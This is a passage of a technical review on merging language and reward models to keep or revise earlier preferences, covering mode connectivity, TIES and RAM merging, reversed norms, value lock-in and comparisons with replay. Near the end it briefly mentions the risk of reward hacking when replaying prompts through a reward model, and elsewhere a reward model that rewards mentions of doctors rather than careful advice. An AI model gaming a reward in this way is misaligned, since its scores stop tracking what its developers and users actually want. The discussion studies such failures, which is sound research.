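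A reward model is built in much the same way, by adding a new final layer to a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it. Suppose one run on the cautious dataset learns to reward any mention of a doctor, while another learns to reward warnings that match the symptom. Both could rank nearly all the training pairs correctly and disagree only on unusual ones, such as a pair in which one answer sends someone with a cold to hospital. If the two runs ended up in separate clusters, their average could do worse than either model, even on familiar pairs. This is an inference from classifiers, but it shows why two reward models with similar accuracy may not average well.

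Longer pre-training may reduce the risk. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer, showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its fine-tuned versions were similar in size to BERT's. Training only BERT's final layer before fine-tuning the rest greatly reduced the barriers and nearly eliminated the clusters. WARM includes this step. Juneja and colleagues point out that the step also makes the models more alike, so combining them brings less benefit.

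### Reordered experts and different optimizers

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of reordering. In these models, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes. Reordering the experts and the router's outputs in the same way leaves the function unchanged, just as swapping the hidden units does.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, replaced ordinary layers in pre-trained transformers with newly initialised expert layers and trained only the new layers, using several random seeds. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and a poor match between two models could leave the loss barrier between them almost as high as with no matching. Matching the experts and then their hidden units removed most of the barrier. In image tests with four experts that all contributed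 to every output, matching reduced the barrier's excess over that of the best order to at most 3.4% of its original size, on average. Matching also produced low-loss straight lines between versions of GPT-2, a language model.

If the cautious and direct policies both come from one mixture-of-experts SFT model, they inherit the same expert order, so this problem should not arise. It could arise if the developer added new experts to each copy separately. Averaging routers that use only the few highest-scoring experts carries another risk, because a small change in a router's weights can send a token to a different expert and change the output abruptly.

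Different optimizers can also lead to disconnected solutions, at least in theory. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimizer, with the newer Muon. They constructed a problem for a network with two hidden units in which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. Solutions from the same optimizer are connected by paths with zero loss, once their hidden units are in matching order.

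Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiments do not show the same separation. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 30 to 50 million parameters, from scratch. Even between aligned models trained with the same optimizer, the straight line had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the dataset. Adding one trained bend to the path between the aligned models reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06. A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, with the loss staying between about 3.48 and 3.55.

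In these models, separate training from scratch was therefore enough to produce a barrier, even with the same optimizer. A bent path is little help to a developer who wants to merge models without much compute, because finding the bend takes further training. The experiments do not show whether changing optimizers between two rounds of preference training would spoil a merge.

### Barriers that appear only in the whole network

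Two models can have a barrier between them even if each layer can be averaged safely on its own. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) found this with the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Averaging all the layers produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer and keeping the others from one model did not.

A small 12-layer GPT-like language model mostly behaved the same way. The exceptions included the last layer when it shared its weights with the first, and some early layers when the models started from different weights and were trained with a low learning rate. Averaging the last layer also caused a considerable barrier between pairs of the smaller Pythia language models trained on different data.

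A network without nonlinear units shows one reason for the difference. Its output is linear in the weights of any one layer, so when only that layer changes, the squared error follows a bowl-shaped curve that never rises above the straight line joining the error values at its two ends. When every layer changes at once, the changes multiply, and the error curve can have a hump.

Adilova and colleagues also averaged ResNet18's layers cumulatively, starting from either the input or the output. In both cases, the barrier appeared when they reached the middle layers. Using the barrier to choose which layers to leave unmerged brought no significant benefit in their federated-learning tests. The layers that cause a barrier are not necessarily the ones that store a particular skill or preference.

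The direction of a weight change mattered more than its size. In image transformers, random changes to a layer did much less damage than equally large changes towards another model. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it will merge.

### Merging after reinforcement learning

Some kinds of training leave models easier to merge. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on five skills: mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking documents. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, then merged the resulting models in pairs. The table shows how much of the original average score was lost, calculated from the five task scores:

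| Merging method | Loss after supervised training (%) | Loss after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 26 | 17 |
| Task arithmetic | 22 | 8 |
| TIES | 23 | 7 |
| TIES with random dropping (DARE) | 23 | 7 |

The published average losses for supervised training are slightly lower, at 18% to 22%, because the paper's starting average does not match its five task scores. TIES discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest before averaging.

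For instruction following, the difference held across three base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Merging with TIES changed the scores of supervised models by −35.6% to −17.7%, compared with −4.6% to +0.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning. But even with reinforcement learning, plain averaging lowered the score on logic puzzles from 85.2 to 37.8.

Reinforcement learning changed the weights much less than supervised training did. For mathematics, the total change had a length of 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.50 after supervised training. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy learning from its own answers, which are already likely under its current weights. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave a length of 2.36.

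The updates also shrink as the policy improves. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right with probability p, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.02 when p = 0.99. Learning from wrong answers also seems to help. When Ren and colleagues removed the wrong answers' contribution to training, the models scored lower and lost more performance when merged.

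These results may not carry over fully to preference training. A reward model usually gives different scores to two acceptable answers, so the updates don't necessarily shrink as they do when every answer is correct. DPO on a fixed dataset also lacks the benefit of learning from the policy's own current answers.

### Why plain averaging can still weaken these models

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that small, compatible updates avoid one problem but remain vulnerable to another. The paper examines three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Counting only changes larger than 10⁻⁵, the coding agent differed from the original in 3.2% of its weights, the tool-using agent in 46.2%, and the long-document agent in 54.3%.

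If only one of M agents changes a weight, an equal average shrinks that change to 1/M, even though it conflicts with no other agent's changes. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. They tested it by adding only an agent's unique changes to the original model. At full strength, these changes clearly improved the agent's own skill and did almost no harm to the others. At a third of their strength, much of the improvement disappeared.

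Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), averages a weight only over the agents that changed it, so unique changes keep their full size. The table compares it with task arithmetic, averaging the published scores within each skill:

| Skill | Specialist agent | Task arithmetic | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40.7 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Tool use | 73.6 | 61.6 | 76.4 |
| Long documents | 78.9 | 71.1 | 76.2 |

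Task arithmetic weakened tool use and long-document work but not coding, although the coding agent had changed the fewest weights. Overlap may explain this, since only 6.3% of the coding agent's changes were unique to it, compared with 40.8% and 47.5% for the other two agents. Dilution therefore depends on how many of a model's changes are unique to it, not simply on how few weights it changed.

A version called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes by up to 20% to compensate for losses in the shared weights. It raised the average score over all 12 tests from 64.8 to 66.6. The chosen strength scored best of the five compared on these tests, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

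These findings are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues because a merge can lose a skill in two ways. Another model's changes can interfere with the skill, or averaging can shrink the changes that produced it. Reinforcement learning seems to reduce interference, but it doesn't prevent shrinkage. This would explain why reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training was larger with TIES and task arithmetic than with plain averaging, which halves any change found in only one of the two models.

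In the running case, the developer can mostly avoid diluting the cautious changes by starting the direct policy's training from the cautious policy, as in the merging schedules.

### Geometry conflict and forgetting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, offer an account of why some later updates erase earlier learning and others do not. For each weight matrix, they start with the update Δ and calculate C = ΔᵀΔ, which records the input directions on which the update acts and how strongly it acts on them. Leaving aside a projection and a small stabilising constant, the conflict between two updates is

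$$\gamma = \frac{\operatorname{tr}C_1+\operatorname{tr}C_2-2\operatorname{tr}\big((C_1^{1/2}C_2\,C_1^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)}{\operatorname{tr}C_1+\operatorname{tr}C_2}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 0 if the two matrices C are identical and 1 if the updates act on entirely separate directions.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks, and measured forgetting as the drop from each old task's best earlier score. The mismatch between the task updates and the model's accumulated changes had a rank correlation of 0.59 with forgetting, compared with 0.48 for the size of the update and 0.30 for conflict between pairs of task updates. The correlation between this mismatch and forgetting was much stronger in large models, at 0.86 with 14 billion parameters and 0.16 with 0.6 billion. A new update's effect therefore seems to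 depend on everything the model has learned so far, not just on the previous task.

Wang and colleagues also built a merging method that uses geometry conflict to decide how strongly to correct each layer. After training on 14 academic subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% with this method, 62.9% with the best earlier merging method and 55.2% with sequential fine-tuning. Joint training reached 65.3%. The conflict measure may contribute little to the gain. In a test on the smallest model, replacing the layer-by-layer control with a uniform correction lowered accuracy only from 27.1% to 26.7% or 26.8%.

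All of this concerns academic knowledge, mathematics and code. For preferences, the measure has a serious flaw, because Δ and −Δ give the same C. A direct update that exactly reversed the cautious one would have a geometry conflict of zero with it, so a low value cannot replace a test on held-out cautious pairs.

### Checking the path before choosing λ

A developer can look for these failures by merging the two models at several values of λ and testing each merge on old and new held-out pairs. Juneja and colleagues tested 11 evenly spaced points on 512 examples, and 256 examples gave the same clusters. Comparing every pair of 100 BERT models took 114 GPU-hours, or less than two minutes per pair. Larger models would take longer, but the check requires no training.

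The developer should use the same pairs at every λ, so that an unusually easy or hard sample affects all points alike. The results should then be compared with a straight line between the two original models' scores. Invented figures for the running case show why both sets are necessary:

| λ (direct model's share) | Cautious pairs, accuracy (%) | Straight line | Direct pairs, accuracy (%) | Straight line |
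|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 78 | 75 | 64 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 62 | 65 | 74 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

The curve for the cautious pairs dips in the middle, so an equal merge would lose more caution than expected. Testing only the direct pairs would miss this, because their results suggest a smooth path and favour a large λ. At λ = 0.25, the merge keeps nearly all the caution and gains nine points on direct pairs. If both curves dipped sharply, the developer would do better to keep the models separate or train again with old data.

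Some of the points should lie close to the two original models. *BUMP* reports that image classifiers often improve slightly when their weights move about 10% of the way toward another model's. For separately trained and aligned ResNet-20 models at 16 times the usual width, the average gain was 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain. The effect is far too small to detect with 512 preference pairs, where the standard error is about two percentage points, so a slight peak near one end is not evidence that the merge has restored an old preference.

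The usual held-out pairs can also miss a change in the rule a model follows. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between two MNLI models along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant while the loss on misleading HANS pairs rose. The developer therefore also needs a small diagnostic set. For medical caution, it could pair a reckless answer that mentions a doctor in passing with a careful answer that explains which symptoms are urgent. A merged reward model that prefers the reckless answer still rewards mentions of doctors but no longer tracks whether the advice is careful.

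## What happens when old and new preferences contradict each other?

A smooth path between two models' weights doesn't help if the new annotators have reversed an old norm. Every merged model along that path must then favour either the old or the new dataset, or ignore the norm altogether.

### A reversed norm in the feature model

The toy model that Ramé and colleagues used for averaged reward models, in which one layer detects features and the next weights them, shows why. Suppose both reward models detect whether an answer about a cold sends the reader to a doctor. The cautious model gives this feature a weight of +1 and the direct model gives it −1. Averaging leaves the shared detector intact, so only the second layer changes. With λ as the direct model's share, the norm's weight in the merge is

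$$(1-\lambda)(+1) + \lambda(-1) = 1-2\lambda$$

The merged model follows the old norm if λ is below one half and the new norm if λ is above it. At one half, the feature has no effect. No λ keeps both norms. Keeping the models separate and ensembling their predictions doesn't help either, because the ensemble gives the feature the same weight, 1 − 2λ.

The two models in this example have perfect linear mode connectivity, but their equal merge doesn't favor either team's preferred answer. If the cautious model scores the cautious answer g points higher, the merge scores it (1 − 2λ)g points higher, so an equal merge scores both answers the same. The loss is convex in this gap, so it never rises above the straight line between the two models' losses. For g = 2, the loss on cautious pairs is 0.13 for the cautious model, 2.13 for the direct model and 0.69 for the equal merge, well below the interpolated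 1.13.

The tipping point is at one half only if the cautious model learned the norm as strongly as the direct model learned its reversal. If the cautious model's weight is c and the direct model's is −d, the norm vanishes when the direct model's share, λ, equals c/(c + d). A direct model that learned the reversal three times as strongly would cancel the old norm with a share of 25%.

When λ is close to ½, the old and new preferences nearly cancel, so most comparisons depend on the other norms the models have learned. At λ = ½, the choice depends entirely on whatever else the models reward, including any shared bias towards long or confident answers.

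A merged policy can also write an answer that both teams would accept. Suppose the cautious policy sends the user to a doctor 70% of the time, names a dose with a warning 29% of the time, and names a dose alone 1% of the time. The direct policy has the first and last figures swapped. If merging roughly averages the log-probabilities of these answers, an equal merge gives the dose with a warning 63% of the time and each of the others 18%. But if the teams disagree on whether to name a dose at all, no answer would satisfy both. The equal merge would then give each team's answer half the time, and a user who asked twice could get opposite advice.

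### Norms that apply in different places

The teams may disagree about colds but agree about chest pain. A merged model could in principle apply each norm in the right situation if it represents the two situations separately.

Suppose the cautious model gives a weight of +1 to sending a reader to a doctor in both situations. The direct model gives −1 for colds. Its annotators never judged chest pain, but the lesson spills over, giving a weight of −s there. The merged weights are

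$$\text{colds: } 1-2\lambda, \qquad \text{chest pain: } 1-(1+s)\lambda$$

The developer wants the first to be negative and the second positive, which requires

$$\tfrac12 < \lambda < \frac{1}{1+s}$$

With no spill-over, any λ between 0.5 and 1 works. If half the lesson spills over (s = 0.5), λ must be between 0.5 and 0.67, and if all of it does, no λ works. Even when λ is in the working range, the norms are weak. With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the weights are only −0.2 for colds and +0.1 for chest pain, so other features could easily outweigh both. Shares that vary between prompts, as in the method of Kong and colleagues, would avoid the problem.

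### Measuring conflict before training

A developer can estimate how much two sets of preferences conflict before training anything. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two ways to do this. The first is the conflict rate, which is the share of answer pairs on which the two objectives prefer different answers. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores across answers written by the SFT model.

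They trained policies with MODPO, an extension of DPO to two objectives. It trains on helpfulness pairs and replaces the quantity inside DPO's logistic function with

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d-(1-w)m\big)$$

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, and d is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The term m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, under a reward model for the second objective. When this reward model scores the preferred answer lower, m is negative and z is already larger, so the pair changes the policy less.

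Helpfulness was always the first objective. Human annotators had scored the HelpSteer data, and GPT-4 had scored the UltraFeedback data:

| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict rate (%) | Score correlation | Weights w at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 2.7 | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 6.7 | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20.2 | 0.10 | two of five |
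| Longer answers | HelpSteer | 22.6 | −0.16 | one of six |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 77.4 | 0.16 | none |
| Instruction following | UltraFeedback | 16.4 | 0.88 | none |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 0.85 | none |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19.2 | 0.81 | none |

The measures predicted the HelpSteer results well. Low weights on helpfulness made answers shorter, and high weights made them more helpful, as expected from a conflict rate of 77%.

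They failed on UltraFeedback, apparently because the trained policies wrote long, repetitive answers, some averaging over 900 words. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. The scores for honesty and instruction following were then slightly above the SFT model's at every weight, while those for truthfulness were still below. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the answers improved or only received higher scores from that model.

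In the running case, the developer could estimate the conflict rate by asking the direct annotators to relabel a sample of cautious pairs. If the teams disagree on a share c of the pairs, a model's rates of agreement with the old and new labels cannot add up to more than 2 − c, whether the model is merged or jointly retrained. At c = 20%, a model could agree with each team on 90% of pairs, or with one on 100% and the other on 80%.

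Some of this disagreement is noise, since annotators with identical norms also disagree. The developer should therefore compare the conflict rate with the rate of disagreement within each team.

### Merging along a trade-off

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether merging can replace training at a chosen trade-off. They trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF at six weights between harmlessness (w = 0) and helpfulness (w = 1), then averaged the LoRA adapters of neighbouring models. They compared each merge with a model trained directly at the weight halfway between its neighbours. The table gives scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and harm:

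| Helpfulness weight w | Helpfulness, trained directly | Helpfulness, merged | Harm, trained directly | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

Across four of these weights, leaving out 0.5, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.14 points. Using the nearest trained model instead gave a difference of 1.69. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither shortcut reliably matches direct training. But their measure counts any difference as an error, even when the merged model did better. At w = 0.3, the merged model was more helpful and less harmful than the directly trained one. At 0.9, it was 2.1 points more helpful and 0.45 points more harmful.

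Merging did not remove the conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. From one extreme model to the other, helpfulness rose from −2.2 to 8.5 and harm from −2.4 to 13.2. The merged models scored close to the midpoints between their neighbours, so they stayed on roughly the same trade-off. The experiment used one training run per weight and never merged the two extremes, although merging them would have been closer to merging the cautious and direct policies.

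### Opposed rewards for images

In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) merged models trained on opposed rewards. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune two copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, one to produce images that compress well as JPEG files and the other to produce images that score well on aesthetics. The compression reward favours smooth images with little detail, while the aesthetic reward favours fine detail. The model trained for compression scored 1.52 on compression and −0.40 on aesthetics.

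They compared rewarded soups, which average the specialists' weights, with a method that keeps both models and averages their outputs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, their method averages the changes that the two specialists would make. They also tested a milder conflict between aesthetics and how well the image matches the prompt. With equal weight on both rewards, the scores on 1,000 test prompts were:

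| Method | Compression | Aesthetics | Prompt match (milder test) | Aesthetics (milder test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Averaged outputs | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Trained on the equal mix | not reported | not reported | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The soup did poorly on the opposed rewards, but the conflict cannot be the only reason, because averaging the same two models' outputs did much better on both. In the milder test, the soup scored far below the midpoints between the two specialists' scores, which were 0.11 for prompt match and 0.15 for aesthetics. Averaging the weights therefore hurt performance even when the rewards weren't directly opposed. Cheng and colleagues also found that the soup's average gain over the original model shrank from 0.14 with two rewards to 0.05 with four, while the gain from averaging outputs fell only from 0.46 to 0.41.

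A poor merge of conflicting preferences can therefore have two causes. If the line between the models is curved, averaging their outputs may help, although here it doubled the time per image from 5.5 to 11.1 seconds. If the norms are reversed, averaging outputs is limited by the same weight of 1 − 2λ. Compression and aesthetics were not exact opposites, since some images did fairly well on both. The scores came from the reward models used in training, and neither reward was older.

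### Letting the larger change win

Some merging methods avoid cancellation by picking a winner for each weight. The best known is TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

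The developer then multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the starting weights. When two models change a weight in opposite directions, the merge keeps only the larger change, much as in MagMax. *SimMerge* (2026) writes out this two-model form.

When a norm has been reversed, choosing the sign of each weight's change means choosing between the old norm and the new. If the direct task vector is exactly −1.2 times the cautious one, an equal average nearly cancels the two, leaving −0.1 times the cautious vector. TIES instead picks the direct change in every weight it keeps, because the direct changes are 20% larger, so the merged model follows only the new norm. If the developer multiplied the cautious vector by 1.3 before the merge, the merged model would follow only the old norm. In practice, TIES would probably pick some changes from each model, and the effect on the norm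 would be hard to predict.

The size of a weight change is a poor reason to prefer one norm over another, because it can depend on the learning rate, the length of training and the number of examples, as it did when Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusal model with a grading model.

Yadav and colleagues showed that signs matter a great deal for ordinary tasks. Reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of changes steadily destroyed performance, while reversing all the others had little effect. They also merged 11 models fine-tuned from the language model T0-3B on tasks such as completing sentences and resolving pronouns. Plain averaging had a mean score of 58.0, and TIES had 66.4. TIES scored 72.0 when it used the signs from a model trained jointly on all the tasks, close to the joint model's 73.1. The usual vote therefore chooses many signs poorly, and finding better ones took joint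 training.

Better signs would not resolve a conflict between norms. The 11 tasks were compatible, so one model could do them all well. If two datasets contradict each other, the signs from joint training will depend on how much data each contributed. A sign conflict in the weights also isn't evidence of a conflict between norms, since Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between models trained on the same task.

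### Should the old norm survive?

When norms are reversed, a developer who chooses λ or a rule such as TIES is deciding whose judgement should count. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues argue that alignment over time means deciding which values to preserve, update or activate only in certain contexts. They contrast this with continual pre-training, which usually treats old knowledge as facts to remember rather than commitments people may want to revise.

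When old and new preferences conflict, developers must decide how much the new ones should override the old, whether safety rules should outrank local preferences, and whether different domains or cultures need different norms. A single merging weight, λ, settles only the first question. It applies equally to everything the model learned from the cautious annotators, from urgent warnings to a preference for long sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest storing safety rules in frozen layers and updating helpfulness in small adapters, which would let a developer protect some norms without preserving all of them.

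One reason to keep an old norm is stability, since people may rely on an assistant that warns them about dangerous symptoms. Another is protection against a bad batch of labels. Suppose a new team misreads its guidelines and reverses a norm by mistake. If the developer trains each new model separately from the SFT model and gives it a share α of the running merge, the old norm's weight after k rounds of reversed labels is

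$$2(1-\alpha)^k-1$$

With α = 0.3, the weight is 0.40 after one bad round and −0.02 after two. One bad round therefore weakens the norm without reversing it, which gives the developer time to notice the mistake. With α = 0.2, it takes four bad rounds to reverse the norm.

Merging also delays corrections. Suppose the cautious annotators also preferred answers that attributed women's chest pain to anxiety, and the new team deliberately reversed this preference. The merge would retain the prejudice along with the useful caution, because both are part of one task vector and λ cannot separate them. Merging could also hide the decision from users, who would see neither the old labels nor the reasons for keeping them.

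The case for retention is therefore strongest when the new annotators never considered the old norm or their labels look like a mistake, and weakest when informed annotators deliberately changed the answer to the same question. Tsoi and Dönmez would use conflict measures only to flag possible trade-offs and let the people affected decide which ones a system should offer. For medical advice, this would mean showing doctors and patients the contested pairs instead of asking them to approve a value of λ.

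### A possible test across centuries

Moral change over centuries is a harder test than a switch from cautious to direct advice. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide data and models that could support such a test in *ProgressGym*. They worry more about keeping old values than losing them. They think AI systems trained on today's preferences could reinforce those preferences in users and entrench moral mistakes that nobody yet recognises. They call this value lock-in and cite the abolition of slavery as an example of the kind of moral progress it might prevent.

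They collected 38 GB of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text, making 18 models. They then taught the models to follow instructions using examples chosen to be free of moral preferences. A set of 5,104 questions measures each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as its choices between conflicting moral rules.

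The benchmark has three tasks: following values as they change, predicting later values, and influencing simulated humans without holding back their moral progress. The baseline methods retrain a model on each century's preferences, starting either from the previous century's model or from the original one. When Qiu and colleagues tested how well models followed changing values, the starting point hardly mattered for DPO (7.03 against 6.91). With RLHF, starting from the original model did better (4.28 against 3.58). They call these results exploratory. The scores reward closeness to current or later values, so a model that retained medieval morality would score badly.

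Nobody appears to have published an experiment that merges these models. The nearest work merges models from different years and tests them on the years between, as Nylund and colleagues did for news and political affiliation. In *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024), a model interpolated between models of scientific text from years on either side of 2014 performed about as well on three prediction tasks as the actual 2014 model. Neither experiment measured moral values or agreement with the older period. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) warns that merging is known to be difficult when models learned from very different datasets, as models from distant periods may have.

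To test the feature model, a researcher could merge the sixteenth- and twenty-first-century models at several values of λ and ask each merged model the 5,104 questions. If the feature model is right, values that both centuries share should survive at every λ, while reversed values should weaken, vanish and then change direction as λ changes. One of ProgressGym's methods for predicting values already assumes that every century's preference dataset contains the same pairs of answers. With such data, a researcher could measure retention only on the pairs whose labels had flipped.

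The century models would need checking first. Qiu and colleagues found that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and the training texts are mostly in English with little cultural diversity. If a merged model showed no sixteenth-century values, the reason might be that the sixteenth-century model never learned them.

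## When does merging keep earlier preferences better than retraining?

Merging usually retains more of what a model learned earlier than training on the new data alone does. Results are mixed when merging is compared with training that also includes old data, through replay or joint retraining. Nearly all of those mixed results concern skills, such as classifying text or answering questions about images, rather than preferences.

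### Cost, old data and reversal

Suppose a developer receives five preference datasets of equal size, one after another, and each takes one unit of training:

| Option | Total training | What the developer must keep | How to change the balance later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 5 | Latest model | Train again |
| Replay, adding 10% old pairs | 5.4 | Latest model and a sample of old pairs | Train again |
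| Joint retraining from the SFT model | 15 | SFT model and all old pairs | Train again |
| Merging | 5 | Older and newer models | Choose another λ |

Joint retraining takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units over five rounds because each round repeats all the earlier ones. Merging is the easiest to reverse, since λ = 0 restores the old model exactly. If the developer trained each model separately, starting from the SFT model, they can also remove a model trained on a bad dataset from the merge without affecting the others.

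The saving in compute may not matter much for small preference datasets. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, a DPO stage on up to 9,000 pairs took about 281 steps on one 48 GB GPU. The saving matters more when each round involves reinforcement learning on a large model.

### Compared with training on new data alone

In *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging*, Sokar, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained Google's PaliGemma on six sets of questions about images, one after another. At each stage, they copied the current LoRA adapter, trained the copy on the new questions, and averaged the two adapters with equal weight.

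Their full method, PAM, also limits disagreement between the two adapters during training. At intervals, it looks for weights whose sign has flipped. If such a weight was among the largest half in the old adapter, PAM resets it to its old value. The results, averaged over three task orders, were:

| Method | Final accuracy on all six tasks (%) | Accuracy on each new task before merging (%) | After merging (%) |
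|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 43.4 | 76.3 | – |
| Plain merging | 47.4 | 76.3 | 66.0 |
| PAM | 49.9 | 76.3 | 66.1 |
| Joint training | 73.9 | – | – |

PAM closed only about a fifth of the gap between sequential and joint training, and merging lowered accuracy on the task just learned by about ten points. Sokar and colleagues also report that PAM halved forgetting, from 39.5 points to 19.5. But they measured forgetting in merged models from the accuracy after merging, so this figure excludes the ten-point drop, and final accuracy is the fairer comparison.

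Merging made final accuracy depend less on task order. The standard deviation of accuracy across the three orders was 8.2 points for sequential fine-tuning, 0.4 for plain merging and 1.7 for PAM. This is useful because a developer cannot choose the order in which preferences change.

Zhou, Wu and Wei (2025), in *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces*, found the same with T5-large on four text tasks. Across three orders, final accuracy ranged from 59.7% to 75.0% without merging and from 74.4% to 77.0% with it. Their merge keeps the larger change for each weight, much as MagMax does. They also tested a training penalty on large weight changes, which is stronger when a change opposes the sign of earlier ones. The average accuracies were:

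| Method | Four tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter for each task, all added together | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| With merging | 76.1 | 70.5 |
| With the penalty | 78.6 | 73.6 |
| With both | 79.6 | 75.5 |

Like merging, the penalty needs no old data, and it worked better. Adding merging to the penalty gained only one or two more points. A developer who still controls the new training run can therefore get most of the benefit from the penalty alone.

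A lower learning rate can also make sequential fine-tuning more competitive with merging. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then law. During the law training, they repeatedly averaged the current weights with the mathematics model's and continued training from the result. This was only slightly better on both subjects than sequential fine-tuning at half the learning rate. The difference was much larger with Llama 2 7B, which lost nearly all its mathematical ability under sequential fine-tuning but recovered much of it with averaging.

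Averaging during training also did better than a single merge at the end, scoring two points higher in law while retaining almost the same accuracy in mathematics. A stronger pull towards the mathematics model raised the mathematics score from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered the law score from 91.2% to 88.1%.

Merging is sometimes unnecessary because later training does not weaken the earlier preference. In three of the eight sequences that Bhandari and colleagues tested, accuracy on the earlier preference rose slightly during the later training. In one of them, a model was trained on harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and then on helpfulness, and its harmlessness accuracy rose from 95.6% to 95.9%. Averaging the checkpoints from before and after the helpfulness training could have weakened the new preference when the old one needed no protection. Developers should therefore check whether accuracy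 on the earlier preference has fallen before they merge.

### Compared with replay

Kleiman and colleagues compared their method with replay on four text-classification tasks, giving both the same total number of training tokens. Replay drew on 500 stored examples and spent about 10% of its tokens on them after the first task. With all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B in training, the results were:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
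|---|---|---|
| Averaging during training | 78.4 | 118 |
| Replay | 78.8 | 133 |
| Both | 79.8 | 131 |

The difference between the first two is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Combining them worked best, so a developer who has some old pairs can use both.

With adapters on the larger Qwen3-14B, averaging scored 79.9% and replay 78.6%, and averaging took 18.5% less time in a controlled test. Compared with a more complex method that uses both merging and replay, averaging was 2.7 points behind at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.4 behind at 8 billion and 1.0 ahead at 14 billion, but the gap was smaller at 32 billion, so its advantage didn't grow steadily with model size.

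In the image experiments by Udandarao and colleagues, merging also worked better in larger models. When each stage started from a running merge, models of up to 1.37 billion parameters learned about as much new material as the replay baseline and retained at least as much general ability.

Replaying old data may not help if an earlier policy wrote the answers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a sequence of reasoning tasks. Replaying an earlier policy's answers gave a final average of 47.5%, compared with 49.9% without replay. When the current policy wrote new answers to the old prompts, the average rose to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% from joint training.

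A weak result for replay may reflect how the experimenters implemented it. For RLHF, the developer could keep the prompts and reward model used to train caution, then score the current policy's new answers. Policy training would then need no stored preference pairs. But the risk of reward hacking is greater than in reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer.

For reward models, the work of Su and colleagues on visual understanding also favours adding suitable data over merging.

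### Compared with joint training

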